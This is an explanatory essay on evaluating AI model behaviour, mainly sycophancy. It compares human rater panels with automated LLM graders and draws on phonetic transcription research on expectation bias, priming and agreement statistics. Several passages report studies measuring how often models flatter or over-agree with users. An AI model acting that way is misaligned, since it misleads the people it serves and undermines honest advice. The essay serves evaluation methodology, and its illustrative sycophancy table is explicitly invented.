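# When human judgments and instrument readings of AI model behaviour disagree

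## Two ways to measure the same behaviour

Evaluating an AI model means finding out how it behaves, such as how often it answers correctly or flatters the user. Evaluators can ask people, called raters, to read the model's output and judge it, or they can run a fixed procedure that produces a value, called an instrument reading, without anyone judging the output. Raters' judgments and instrument readings of the same output often disagree, and someone then has to work out why and decide which number to report.

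Phonetics, the study of speech sounds, has had a version of this problem since at least the early 1960s. Trained listeners write down what they hear in a recording, instruments measure it, and the results do not always match. Phoneticians have had time to study how each method goes wrong.

Sycophancy is a useful example in AI. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) defines it as the tendency of AI systems to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". Any count of sycophantic replies therefore depends on how much agreement someone considers excessive.

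### Instruments for AI behaviour

An automated grader is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score another model's output. Many papers call it a large language model (LLM) judge. The evaluator gives it a written criterion and the output to be judged, either alone or with others for comparison. The grader returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation.

The details of this set-up vary between studies. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at how later studies used SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had rated for fluency and other qualities. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies that tested graders against those ratings used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one gave its grader no definition of fluency. The instrument is therefore the model,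 prompt and scale together, and changing any of them can change the reading.

Companies act on such readings. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the AI company Anthropic used a grader built on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked its assistant for advice about their own lives. The grader assessed whether the assistant pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then built training data aimed at relationship advice. To protect users' privacy, staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand, and the company acknowledges that the grader may have misclassified some conversations.

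A test suite is a fixed set of inputs with a rule, written in advance, for deciding whether each output passes. In programming, the rule usually involves running the model's code and comparing the results with known answers. For sycophancy, a suite can ask the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to the user's answer. Nobody has to read the replies, but the suite detects only what its author wrote a rule for. A model that gives the right answer both times while flattering the user would pass this sycophancy test.

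A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To build one, a researcher collects replies already labelled as sycophantic or not, records the activations $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the sycophantic replies and low for the others. The probe then computes the same sum for a new reply and classifies the reply as sycophantic if the sum is above a threshold. If the labels came from people or an automated grader, the probe can reproduce their mistakes.

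### Reliability, validity and the reference

Reliability is how closely repeated readings of the same item agree. Validity is how well a reading reflects the property it is meant to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability by making results vary from one application to the next, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing results in the same direction each time. A grader that consistently mistakes politeness for sycophancy may therefore be very reliable, even though the mistake makes its readings less valid.

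Reliability is easier to check than validity because an evaluator can run the grader again. That may be part of why it gets more attention. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) remarks that AI evaluation practice has paid little attention to construct validity, which is whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues find the same imbalance in research on graders.

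To check an instrument's validity, an evaluator has to compare it with something outside it. This is usually a second reading, called the reference, which the evaluator decides to treat as correct. Two numbers then describe how well another measure matches the reference: sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Machine learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and often replace specificity with precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases.

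*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the long-term memory of language models, compared its sycophancy grader with human labels on 50 samples and reported a recall of 80.65%, a precision of 83.33% and an accuracy of 78%. Only one set of counts fits those figures. The grader flagged 25 of the 31 samples that people labelled as failures and passed 14 of the 19 they labelled as acceptable, which is a specificity of about 74%. With so few acceptable samples, a different verdict on one of them would have changed the specificity by about five points.

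### Five hundred replies, judged twice

Suppose that an automated grader reads 10,000 replies from a model and flags 12% of them as sycophantic. A human panel also judges 500 of these replies. The example is invented, and the counts are these:

| | Panel flags | Panel does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 36 | 29 | 65 |
| Grader does not flag | 9 | 426 | 435 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

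The grader and the panel agree on 462 replies, or 92.4%, but most of that agreement comes from the 426 replies that neither flagged. This is one reason evaluators also report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

The grader flagged 13% of these 500 replies as sycophantic, and the panel flagged 9%. An evaluator who counts only the replies that both flagged gets a rate of 7.2%, and one who counts every reply that either flagged gets 14.8%. The true rate may be outside even that range, since both could have missed the same replies.

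The four counts in the table can't show on their own whether the panel or the grader is right, because either can be used as the reference. If the panel is the reference, the grader has a sensitivity of 80% (36 of 45) and a specificity of 94% (426 of 455), so it looks like a decent instrument that raises too many false alarms. If the grader is the reference, the panel has a sensitivity of 55% (36 of 65) and a specificity of 98% (426 of 435), so it seems to miss nearly half the cases.

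A grader's precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Measured against the panel, the invented grader has about the same sensitivity as the one in *PersistBench* and much better specificity, but its precision is only 55%. The panel flagged 9% of the 500 replies, whereas 62% of the *PersistBench* samples were failures, so a much larger share of the replies here could produce false alarms.

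The gap between 13% and 9% may arise partly because the grader and the panel apply different thresholds to the same quality. Yu and Rau's study provides some evidence that this happens. Ratings by language models reproduced the order of five levels of sycophancy that people had perceived, but the models' calibration differed from that of the human raters. Different thresholds cannot explain all the disagreement in the table, however. If the grader and the panel had ranked all 500 replies identically, the grader's 65 flagged replies would include every reply that the panel flagged, but nine are missing.

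Another option is to review the disputed replies again. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) did this for all 530 cases in which two automated graders disagreed, and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. If a review of the 38 disputed replies in the table gave similar results, the rate would be near 14.8%. The paper also reviewed 100 cases on which the graders agreed and changed 10 of them from a pass to sycophancy, so agreement did not guarantee a correct label either. But this method makes one team's judgment the reference, and a different group might have drawn the line elsewhere.

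Human raters often disagree with one another. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labelled each of 300 responses. A grader matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while the annotators matched one another only 75.2% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favours the grader, because a majority vote smooths out individual errors. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used language-model ratings of about 10,000 conversations as its main measure and found that they correlated strongly with the ratings of human research assistants. This is good evidence that the two sets of ratings track the same thing, but it doesn't establish how often the behaviour occurs, because two sets can rise and fall together while one is consistently much higher.

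So the true rate in the invented example depends on choices the evaluator has to make and defend: which reading to treat as the reference, what to do with replies on which reasonable people differ, how to correct the 12% for the grader's errors, and what the panel may know about the replies while judging them, since beliefs about an item can shift a judgment of it (expectation bias).

### Speech, heard and measured

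Phonetic transcription represents speech as a string of symbols, one for each sound. Ordinary spelling doesn't work for this because one letter can stand for several sounds. The English *c*, for example, is a *k* in "cougar" and an *s* in "cell" (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The standard set of symbols is the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dates from 1888. Munson, Edwards and colleagues (2010) point out in *Deconstructing Phonetic Transcription* that its symbols are categories, whereas speech varies continuously. A transcriber who hears something between *s* and *th* has to choose a symbol, much as a panel member has to call a slightly flattering reply sycophantic or not.

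Fundamental frequency and formants are two acoustic quantities that recur in this literature. Fundamental frequency is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in cycles per second (hertz). Listeners hear it as pitch, but above about 1,000 hertz, equal steps in frequency sound smaller and smaller. Formants are the frequency bands that the mouth and throat amplify, and the lowest two are important for identifying a vowel. In Jurafsky and Martin's examples, these are at 268 and 2,416 hertz for the vowel in "tea" and at 903 and 1,695 hertz for the vowel in "cat".

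Voice onset time applies to stops, consonants such as *p* and *b* that briefly block the air. It is the time from the release of the block to the start of vocal fold vibration, and it is negative if the vibration starts first. *Voice Onset Time (VOT) at 50* (Abramson and Whalen, 2017) traces the measure to a 1964 study of eleven languages.

Phonetics is a useful comparison because researchers can both play a recording to listeners and measure it, and they have spent decades comparing the results. The two sometimes agree. Haskins Laboratories' *Abramson/Lisker VOT Information* describes an experiment in which Spanish speakers identified synthetic syllables whose voice onset time changed in steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds. The listeners sorted the syllables into two clear categories, which matched the values speakers produce fairly well. But voice onset time does not separate Hindi's plain *b*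 from its breathy *bh*, because the two differ in voice quality. Munson and colleagues point out that listeners hear the whole signal, while an acoustic analysis typically covers only a few parameters. They also found that adults judged the same childish pronunciations differently depending on how old they believed the child to be.

The closest parallel to an automated grader is a forced aligner, software that matches a written transcript to a recording and can choose between listed pronunciations. Wester, Kessens and colleagues (2001), in *Obtaining Phonetic Transcriptions*, gave a speech recognizer used this way and nine expert listeners the same 467 decisions about recorded Dutch telephone calls, such as whether the caller pronounced or dropped the *r* in "Amsterdam". The recognizer chose "dropped" systematically more often than the listeners. The listeners also differed significantly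 among themselves.

The researchers held that there is no absolute truth about which sounds a person has produced, so they built a reference for judging who was right. In the first experiment, they used the majority vote of the listeners. In the second, they used a transcription that several transcribers had agreed on, symbol by symbol.

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied items for which more than one rating is reasonable. Evaluators commonly make each rater pick a single answer and then merge the answers into one label. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 8 language models, AI graders chosen this way performed up to 30% worse than those chosen when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

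Nobody seems to have applied the research on transcribers to the evaluation of model behaviour, though this is based on only a handful of searches. The closest work is *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), which tests automated evaluators of synthetic speech on phonetic and other linguistic dimensions and compares them with human ratings. It studies how machine speech sounds, not how a model treats its users. Researchers who evaluate AI have instead borrowed ideas about measurement from the social sciences. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), for example, uses a social science framework to separate the debate over what a concept such as sycophancy should mean from the debate over whether an instrument captures that meaning.

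The comparison with phonetics is therefore an argument by analogy. Results about transcribers suggest where raters and graders may go wrong, but only evidence from AI evaluation can show whether they do. The analogy is weakest for physical measurements. A voice onset time of 60 milliseconds is in the recording whether or not anybody listens, but sycophancy has no equivalent physical quantity because the concept includes a judgment about what is excessive. An automated grader is given the same question as the panel, often with nearly the same instructions, so it is more like a tenth listener in the Dutch experiment than a device that measures time.

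## How expectations change what raters report

The panel in the invented example might have known which model wrote the replies, whether the developer had just trained that model to flatter users less, or which replies the automated grader had flagged. Knowing any of this could change the panel's verdicts on the same replies. Phoneticians have studied how large such shifts are, often by playing the same recording to people who have been led to believe different things about it.

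### Pitch with and without the words

Lieberman (1965), in *On the Acoustic Basis of the Perception of Intonation by Linguists*, tested the Trager-Smith system, a notation for the melody of speech that linguists widely used at the time. The system has four pitch levels, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), four degrees of stress, and three symbols for whether the pitch holds, rises or falls at the end of a phrase. Its inventors held that linguists could hear these features in the sound and use them to work out the grammar of the sentence, which would turn personal judgments into "solidly established objective procedures". Lieberman wanted to know whether linguists were instead working out the grammar from the words, then writing down the pitch that usually goes with it.

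He started with 16 recordings of two men, who each said "They have bought a new car" in eight ways, including bored, frightened, pompous and as a question. An electronic circuit tracked the fundamental frequency of each recording, and a synthesizer turned it into a single vowel, roughly "ah", whose pitch rose and fell as the original had. The first tape of these sounds kept only the pitch and timing of the sentences, and the second also kept their changes in loudness. Two more tapes smoothed out the small, rapid movements in pitch, and a fifth kept the changes in loudness but held the pitch at 120 hertz.

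Two linguists who knew the notation well, Leigh Lisker and Robert Stockwell, transcribed the tapes independently. Lieberman mailed them two tapes every few months, and the experiment took about two years. They transcribed the original recordings, which included the words, only at the end.

The two linguists' pitch levels and phrase-end symbols differed 60% of the time when the words were present. Lieberman then compared each linguist's transcription of the full sentences with the same linguist's transcription of the second tape, which had the same pitch and loudness but no words. Each linguist had changed half of the marks, and the transcriptions made without words were closer to the measured pitch. When the words were present, one linguist marked a stretch of one sentence at about 100 hertz as level 1 and stretches at 85 to 95 hertz as level 2, even though level 1 is supposed to be the lower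 pitch.

One linguist had marked 34 primary and 27 secondary stresses in the full sentences. On the second tape, which had no words, 66% of the primary stresses stayed the same, but only 7% of the secondary ones did. Lieberman suggested that the linguist had inferred the secondary stresses from grammar. This result is harder to interpret than the pitch result because the synthesizer also removed differences between vowels, which may be a genuine cue to stress.

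Two people and one sentence are a very small basis for a general claim. The 60% figure doesn't show that the words caused the linguists to disagree, since Lieberman gives no matching figure for the wordless tapes. The 50% figure is better evidence about the words, but the linguists heard the full sentences last, and their use of the symbols may have drifted over two years. Some of the change would also be ordinary inconsistency. The nearest thing to a baseline is the 15% difference in pitch marks between the first and second tapes, which differed only in loudness. Inconsistency on that scale would leave most of the 50% unexplained. Lieberman gives no figure for the gain in accuracy, only a comparison of the transcriptions with the measured contours.

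When an utterance followed the most common English pattern, a slight rise and then a fall, the linguists were fairly consistent and their marks roughly fitted the measured pitch. Lieberman remarks that if he had studied only such utterances, he might have concluded that the transcriptions were reasonably accurate. The errors appeared in the emotional readings, where the pitch departed from what the words would suggest. A panel of raters tested only on typical replies could also look accurate, because a rater who relies on expectation and one who reads closely will give the same answers on those replies.

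### When knowing more helps

Expectations can improve raters' reports as well as distort them, so Lieberman's work doesn't show that raters should know as little as possible. In *Phonetic expectation and transcription validity*, Oller and Eilers (1975) asked listeners to transcribe the same sequences of child speech under two different ideas of what the child meant. When the supposed meaning changed, so did the transcriptions, and they often included sounds that the meaning predicted but that were not in the recording. Yet in most instances knowing the meaning improved the transcription, presumably by drawing listeners' attention to features of the sound that they had missed the first time.

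Both results make sense if listeners combine what they hear with what they already believe. In probability theory, the rule for doing this is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the verdict were true than if it were false. Suppose that a reply contains wording that is twice as common in sycophantic replies as in others, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A rater who expects 9% of replies to be sycophantic starts from odds of 9 to 91 and ends at 18 to 91, a probability of about 17%. Another rater has heard that the model is a flatterer and expects half of its replies to be sycophantic. This rater starts from even odds and ends at 2 to 1, or 67%. The first rater passes the reply and the second flags it.

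Neither rater has reasoned badly, and if the rumour is true, the second will judge more of the individual replies correctly. But the evaluator wants to count the flags to find out how often the model flatters. The second rater's belief about that rate has already influenced every borderline verdict, so the count partly reflects that belief rather than only the model's behaviour. The problem mostly disappears when the evidence is strong. At a likelihood ratio of 100, the two raters end at 91% and 99%, and both flag the reply. Real raters may rely on a belief much more than this rule would justify.

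Whether raters should see a piece of information therefore depends on what it is about. A sycophancy panel needs to see the user's message, because "you're right" is only sycophantic if the user was wrong (or at least not obviously right). Hiding the message would make the panel miss cases, much as Oller and Eilers' listeners missed sounds. The panel doesn't need the model's name, the date of its last training run or the result the evaluator hopes for. These could lead raters to expect a particular rate of sycophancy before they have measured it, and they don't help define a sycophantic reply.

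Some information helps raters judge a reply but also biases them. A rater checking a medical answer may need a reference answer to judge it competently, but the reference will also make some of the model's mistakes look worse than they are and hide any mistakes it shares. An evaluator has to decide whether the likely gain in independence from withholding the reference is worth the loss in competence.

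### Beliefs about who produced the item

Munson and colleagues tested how much listeners' judgments of a child's speech depend on how old the child seems. They used 200 recordings of children aged two to five saying syllables that began with *s*, *th* or something in between. Before each syllable, listeners heard a child's voice say either "I really like", which made the child seem older, or "I weawwy yike", which made the child seem younger. They then judged whether the *s* was correct. The experiment had three versions, with 15 listeners in each.

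Listeners accepted more sounds as a correct *s* after "I really like", but the effect was small. The phrase explained 10% of the variation left over by the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.10). The type of sound the child had actually made explained 86% on the same measure, so listeners were mostly responding to the sound. They also accepted more sounds, especially those close to *th*, when the instructions didn't mention lisps or speech disorders but were otherwise the same.

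The direction of the age effect is less settled than its existence. In an earlier experiment by Munson, listeners were more willing to accept a *th*-like sound as *s* when the voice resembled a child's. Munson and colleagues call their later result surprising and suggest that listeners who thought they were hearing an older child treated the sound as normal variation, like that in adult speech. Even if they are right, an evaluator who knows only that raters hold some belief about an item can't assume which way the belief will shift their ratings, so can't simply subtract the bias afterwards.

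Training may not reduce bias much either. Munson and colleagues cite an experiment in which graduate students in speech-language pathology performed no differently from undergraduates, but the bias in that experiment was small overall, so training had little to reduce. They also cite a 1996 review that found experience often increases bias, presumably because experienced listeners have firmer expectations about how people ought to speak.

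Other researchers have tried much fainter cues, with mixed results. In a New Zealand experiment, Hay and Drager found that placing stuffed toys in the room, either kiwis or kangaroos and koalas, shifted the vowels listeners reported hearing towards the accent of the matching country. Walker, Szakay and Cox (2019), in *Can kiwis and koalas as cultural primes induce perceptual bias*, based a study of 75 listeners in Australia on that experiment and found no significant difference between the toys. Reversing the order in which listeners heard the options did change their choices for one of the three vowels, which suggests that the task itself was shaping some of the answers.

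Other studies have failed to find an effect of expectation. Alderton (2020), in *Speaker gender and salience in sociolinguistic speech perception*, showed British listeners a man's or a woman's face while they sorted vowels between "ee" and "oo", and found that the face had no significant overall effect. Alderton also lists several earlier studies that found no effect, including a 2015 study by Lawrence of vowels that differ between the north and south of England. *No effect of social priming on speech perception in Norwegian* tested 84 people using a subtle cue (a newspaper) and an explicit one (telling listeners where the speaker came from). The explicit cue produced weak to moderate evidence of no effect, and the results for the subtle cue were close to uninformative.

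There is still some evidence for the effect. *Social Priming in Speech Perception* (Hurring, Hay and colleagues, 2022) tested it again in New Zealand with a better task and a preregistered design. Listeners saw a drawing of a kangaroo, a kiwi or a horse and decided whether something like "f_zzy", with an ambiguous vowel, was a real word. "Fizzy" is a word and "fezzy" isn't, so the answer showed which vowel they had heard. In this experiment and a second one, listeners gave more answers that fitted the Australian pronunciation when shown the kangaroo than when shown the kiwi, but the details of the effect differed between the two experiments. The team included both researchers behind the original toy experiment, so an independent replication would be useful.

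A cue in the speech itself seems to work better. In *Expectation-driven shifts in perception and production* (Wade and Tamminga, 2025), 181 people listened to a speaker with either a Southern or a Midland US accent. The speaker never used the vowel in "bribe", but those who heard the Southern accent still became more willing to accept something like "brahb", a Southern pronunciation of "bribe", as a real word.

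Raters judging text from AI models may also be influenced by knowing, or believing, that a machine wrote it. To test this, Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

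Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, a modest preference. Correct labels lowered the figure to 47.8%, which is no clear preference, and swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. The texts were the same throughout, so the labels alone accounted for the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the two labelled conditions.

The same researchers gave the task to 13 language models, and the labels changed the models' choices much more than the human raters'. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a difference of 34.3 points between correct and swapped. Automated graders therefore need blinding too. A grader whose prompt includes "AI-generated" or a model's name may score the label along with the text, and if a human panel has seen the same label, the two can agree because of the label rather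 than the text.

The labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, so the human raters may have responded to his prestige as well as to the idea that a human wrote the text. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and got shifts of similar size, but only with the language models as judges.

*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study of short fiction, found no reliable effect of labels on people's ratings. Stories labelled as human-written averaged 4.72 on an overall index, those labelled as AI-written 4.52 and unlabelled ones 4.37. If people simply marked AI down, the unlabelled stories should have scored higher than those labelled as AI-written. The 0.20 gap between the human and AI labels is about a seventh of the typical spread in ratings, so the study can't rule out a small bias.

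The studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Haverals and Martin had people choose between two texts shown side by side with contrasting labels, which invites a comparison of the authors. Swapping the labels also changed both options at once. *Know Your Author* compared average ratings of stories under different labels. Evaluators who rank models by asking people which of two answers is better use a design closer to Haverals and Martin's, so they probably have more reason to hide the models' names.

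### Supplied answers

A label is a hint about an item. Sometimes raters get something much stronger, namely an answer.

In 1994 David Bain phoned the emergency services in New Zealand to report that his family had been murdered. A court convicted him of the killings the next year. While police were digitising the recording of the call for his 2009 retrial, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing that nobody had remarked on before. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was mistaken, though they differed on what, if anything, Bain had said. The court had the four seconds cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

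Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, used the recording to test what effect a transcript might have had. Fifty students, most from a course in forensic linguistics, listened to the passage three times. On the first listening, without a hint, nobody heard the officer's phrase, 38% heard no words and about a third heard "I can't breathe", which is phonetically more plausible but may also be wrong. The researchers then told half of the students that some people thought they heard the officer's phrase, and asked whether the caller might have said it. About half of this group accepted it, nearly all with some confidence. On the third listening, the researchers suggested "I can't breathe" instead, and all but one of those who had accepted the officer's phrase changed their minds again.

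The other group received the suggestions in the opposite order. At the second listening, 84% accepted "I can't breathe", but about half of the group then accepted the officer's phrase. The two phrases sound very different, so listeners weren't just confusing similar words. Hearing a better alternative first gave them little protection, which casts doubt on the practice of giving a jury two rival transcripts and trusting it to pick the right one.

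The students answered a rather lenient question, since someone can agree that a caller "might have said" a phrase without having heard it clearly. The experiment also had no group that listened three times without any suggestion. But neither limitation easily explains why some students dropped their first answer. In the group that got the officer's phrase first, 36% had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, and only 16% still reported it after the suggestion.

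Phoneticians often deliberately give transcribers a draft, because correcting one is faster than starting from nothing. Goddijn and Binnenpoorte, in *Assessing Manually Corrected Broad Phonetic Transcriptions in the Spoken Dutch Corpus*, examined a project in which software produced a draft transcription, mostly from dictionary pronunciations, and students corrected it by ear. The students were told to change anything that didn't match the recording, but to keep the software's symbol whenever they were in doubt between two.

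Four students each corrected the same 16 minutes of speech. They changed about 10.5% of the symbols in read speech and 22.5% in spontaneous conversation, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't just accepting the draft. The changes show that the students were working, but not how many of the draft's mistakes they left in. Measuring that would require the same students to transcribe some speech from scratch. The rule of keeping the draft's symbol in doubtful cases also raises agreement automatically, because four students who are all unsure of a sound will all keep the same symbol from the dictionary.

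The study hints at how much a starting point matters. For spontaneous conversation, a second student corrected the first one's work, so two of the six possible pairs of students shared a starting point. Those two pairs agreed on 90.2% and 94.9% of symbols, while the other four agreed on 85.7% to 88.3%. Some of the extra agreement may have come from genuine corrections, since the second pass also appeared to improve accuracy.

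People who label text now often work from a language model's suggestions in much the same way. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. Participants marked which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, came up in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked unaided, while others saw a model's suggested labels as text, as text credited to AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

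People given suggestions weren't any faster, but in most conditions they felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels significantly. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, as they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group. When the researchers scored the model against the assisted labels, its measured performance went up only because the labels had moved closer to its output.

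The invented panel can show how this looks in practice. Suppose that its members had seen the grader's verdicts and given way on 20 of the 38 disputed replies, flagging 15 replies that they would otherwise have passed and passing 5 that they would have flagged. The effect on the grader's apparent performance would be considerable:

| | Panel judges independently | Panel sees the grader's verdicts |
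|---|---|---|
| Replies the panel flags | 45 (9%) | 55 (11%) |
| Agreement with the grader | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Grader's sensitivity against the panel | 80% | 93% |
| Grader's specificity against the panel | 94% | 97% |

Every measure of the grader improves, and the panel's estimate of sycophancy moves towards the grader's. A reader who saw only the right-hand column couldn't tell that this had happened. Some of the 20 changes may have been right, since the grader may have detected things the panel overlooked, but the evaluator can't tell which without the panel's original verdicts.

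### Locking the ratings first

The obvious remedy is to record raters' judgments before they see any of the instrument's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from text, did this and showed annotators the model's output only after their initial decisions. The model had correctly picked up examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Showing the output later keeps most of the benefit of such finds and leaves a record of what people thought on their own.

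Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, describe a stricter version. They were studying how well models judge their own answers in six languages, and they needed to know whether an automated grader could be trusted to mark those answers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They fixed a sample of 1,080 responses before the grader had finished and without using its scores. The sample had one response for every combination of benchmark, model, question language and requested answer language, so nobody could choose cases that suited the grader.
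2. The five authors rated the responses for factual correctness, without help from a language model. They could not see which model had written a response, what the grader had said about it or how confident the model had been.
3. They locked these ratings, and only then joined them to the automated labels.

The grader and the reviewers agreed on 80.3% of the responses that could be compared, with a kappa of 0.60. On one benchmark, a multiple-choice exam, the grader marked 66.0% of answers as correct and the reviewers only 37.9%. The researchers stopped using the grader on that benchmark and checked the chosen option against the answer key. The answer key showed a gap in accuracy of 19.8 percentage points between English and Hindi questions, while the grader's labels would have shown a gap of only 3.8. Reviewers who could see the grader's verdicts might still have caught the problem, but Schroeder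 and colleagues' experiment suggests they would have accepted some of its mistakes.

Locking protects the ratings only from the grader's influence. The five reviewers were also the study's authors, so they knew what it was about, and the agreement figures use only one reviewer's rating of each response. Outside raters would have been less exposed to the hypothesis, but it would have been harder to find people who could follow the questions in all six languages. Locking is also inflexible. After the review, the researchers had to regenerate all of one model's responses because of a problem with its settings, so the 108 ratings of the old responses became useless.

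For a sycophancy panel, an evaluator could reasonably show raters the conversation without the model's name or the grader's verdict, lock their judgments, then reveal the verdict and let them revise. The evaluator keeps both sets, using the first to test the grader and treating the second as a possible improvement on the first. The blind judgments have to come first because raters can't forget a verdict once they have seen it. As in Lieberman's study of linguists, any change on the second pass could come from the new information or simply from a second look. Asking some of the raters to judge the replies again without the verdict would give a baseline for how much people change their minds anyway.

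## How agreement is calculated and what it hides

The obvious way to compare two independent sets of ratings is to count how often they match. This gives a single percentage, which can look acceptable even when the ratings are useless for some of the items.

### One average for 69 labels

Transcribers label each speech sound in the Buckeye corpus, a collection of interviews with forty people from Columbus, Ohio. In *An analysis of coding consistency in the transcription of spontaneous speech*, Raymond tested how consistently they do this. Four transcribers independently labelled the same four minutes of speech, one minute from each of four speakers, using a set of 69 labels. On average, two transcribers gave a sound the same label 79% of the time, and all six pairs were close to that average.

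The labels themselves varied far more. The table gives the share of comparisons involving each label in which the second transcriber had chosen a different one:

| Sound | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| *f* | 3% |
| *s* | 17% |
| *t* | 27% |
| vowel in "beat" | 35% |
| vowel in "bit" | 54% |
| weak first vowel in "about" | 64% |
| vowel in "bit", nasalised | 97% |

The 79% average is too pessimistic for someone studying *f* and far too optimistic for someone studying nasalised vowels.

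Raymond found almost no relationship between how rare a label was and how consistently transcribers used it. Consistency seemed to depend instead on how fine a distinction the label drew. English speakers are practised at hearing the difference between *f* and *v* because it separates words such as "fan" and "van". Nasalising a vowel doesn't turn one English word into another, and transcribers often wrote the plain vowel where a colleague had written the nasalised one. Merging those two labels would have raised average agreement without improving anyone's hearing of the vowels.

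The 79% average leaves out cases where one transcriber labelled a sound and another heard none. Counting them as disagreements would lower it to about 73%. Some disagreements went beyond single sounds. In one stretch of speech, three transcribers heard "and all" and the fourth heard "you know", and both fitted the context.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who hand out labels at random will still agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if both use the same label for nearly everything. Kappa corrects for this:

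$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items the raters agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Kendall, Vaughn and colleagues (2021), in *Considering Performance in the Automated and Manual Coding of Sociolinguistic Variables*, provide a good example. They studied whether African American speakers recorded in Washington, DC, ended words such as "talking" with "-ing" or "-in". Two of the researchers listened to the same 900 words. Both heard "-in" in 569 of them and "-ing" in 227, and they differed on the other 104, so they agreed on 88.4%. If the 104 disagreements split evenly, each coder used "-in" for 69% of the words, and

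$$p_e = 0.69^2 + 0.31^2 = 0.572, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.884 - 0.572}{1 - 0.572} = 0.73$$

which is the value the researchers report. An uneven split would barely change it.

If the coders still agreed on 88.4% of the words but each used "-in" 90% of the time, chance agreement would rise to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa would fall to 0.36. The lower kappa would reflect weaker agreement on "-ing". Each coder would hear "-ing" in only 10% of the words, and both would hear it in about 4%. When one coder heard "-ing", the other would agree only 42% of the time, compared with about 81% in the real data. The high raw agreement would come almost entirely from words that both coders labelled "-in".

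Something similar happened elsewhere in the same study. All seven researchers coded 100 words from two speakers who nearly always said "-in". The published counts imply that pairs of coders agreed about 85% of the time, yet kappa was 0.39. For 1,135 words from a more varied group of speakers, three coders agreed about 91% of the time, and kappa was 0.79. The larger sample left out words that any coder had marked as unusable, a judgment on which the coders often differed. Dropping that option from the smaller sample raised its kappa to 0.54, still well below 0.79. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so a single cut-off for "good" agreement can mislead.

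For the invented sycophancy example, in which the grader flagged 13% of 500 replies and the panel 9%, chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.13 \times 0.09 + 0.87 \times 0.91 = 0.803$$

and the raw agreement of 92.4% becomes a kappa of 0.61. Even that can't reach 1 in this case. The grader flagged 20 more replies than the panel, so they had to disagree at least 20 times, which limits kappa to 0.80. An evaluator can also report agreement on the flags alone. The grader and the panel raised 110 flags between them, and 72 of these (65%) were on replies that both had flagged.

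Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that has a shared cause. When the invented panel saw the grader's verdicts and changed its own on 20 replies to match, raw agreement rose to 96.4% and kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.83, although the panel had become less independent.

As with the Buckeye labels, agreement depends on the categories used. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two people to check texts that language models had written to look like credible information. On the 60 texts that both checked, kappa was only 0.151 with four categories: true, unverifiable, misleading and false. When the researchers merged these into "problematic" and "not problematic", kappa was 1.000, because all the disagreements had been between "true" and "unverifiable", which both counted as "not problematic".

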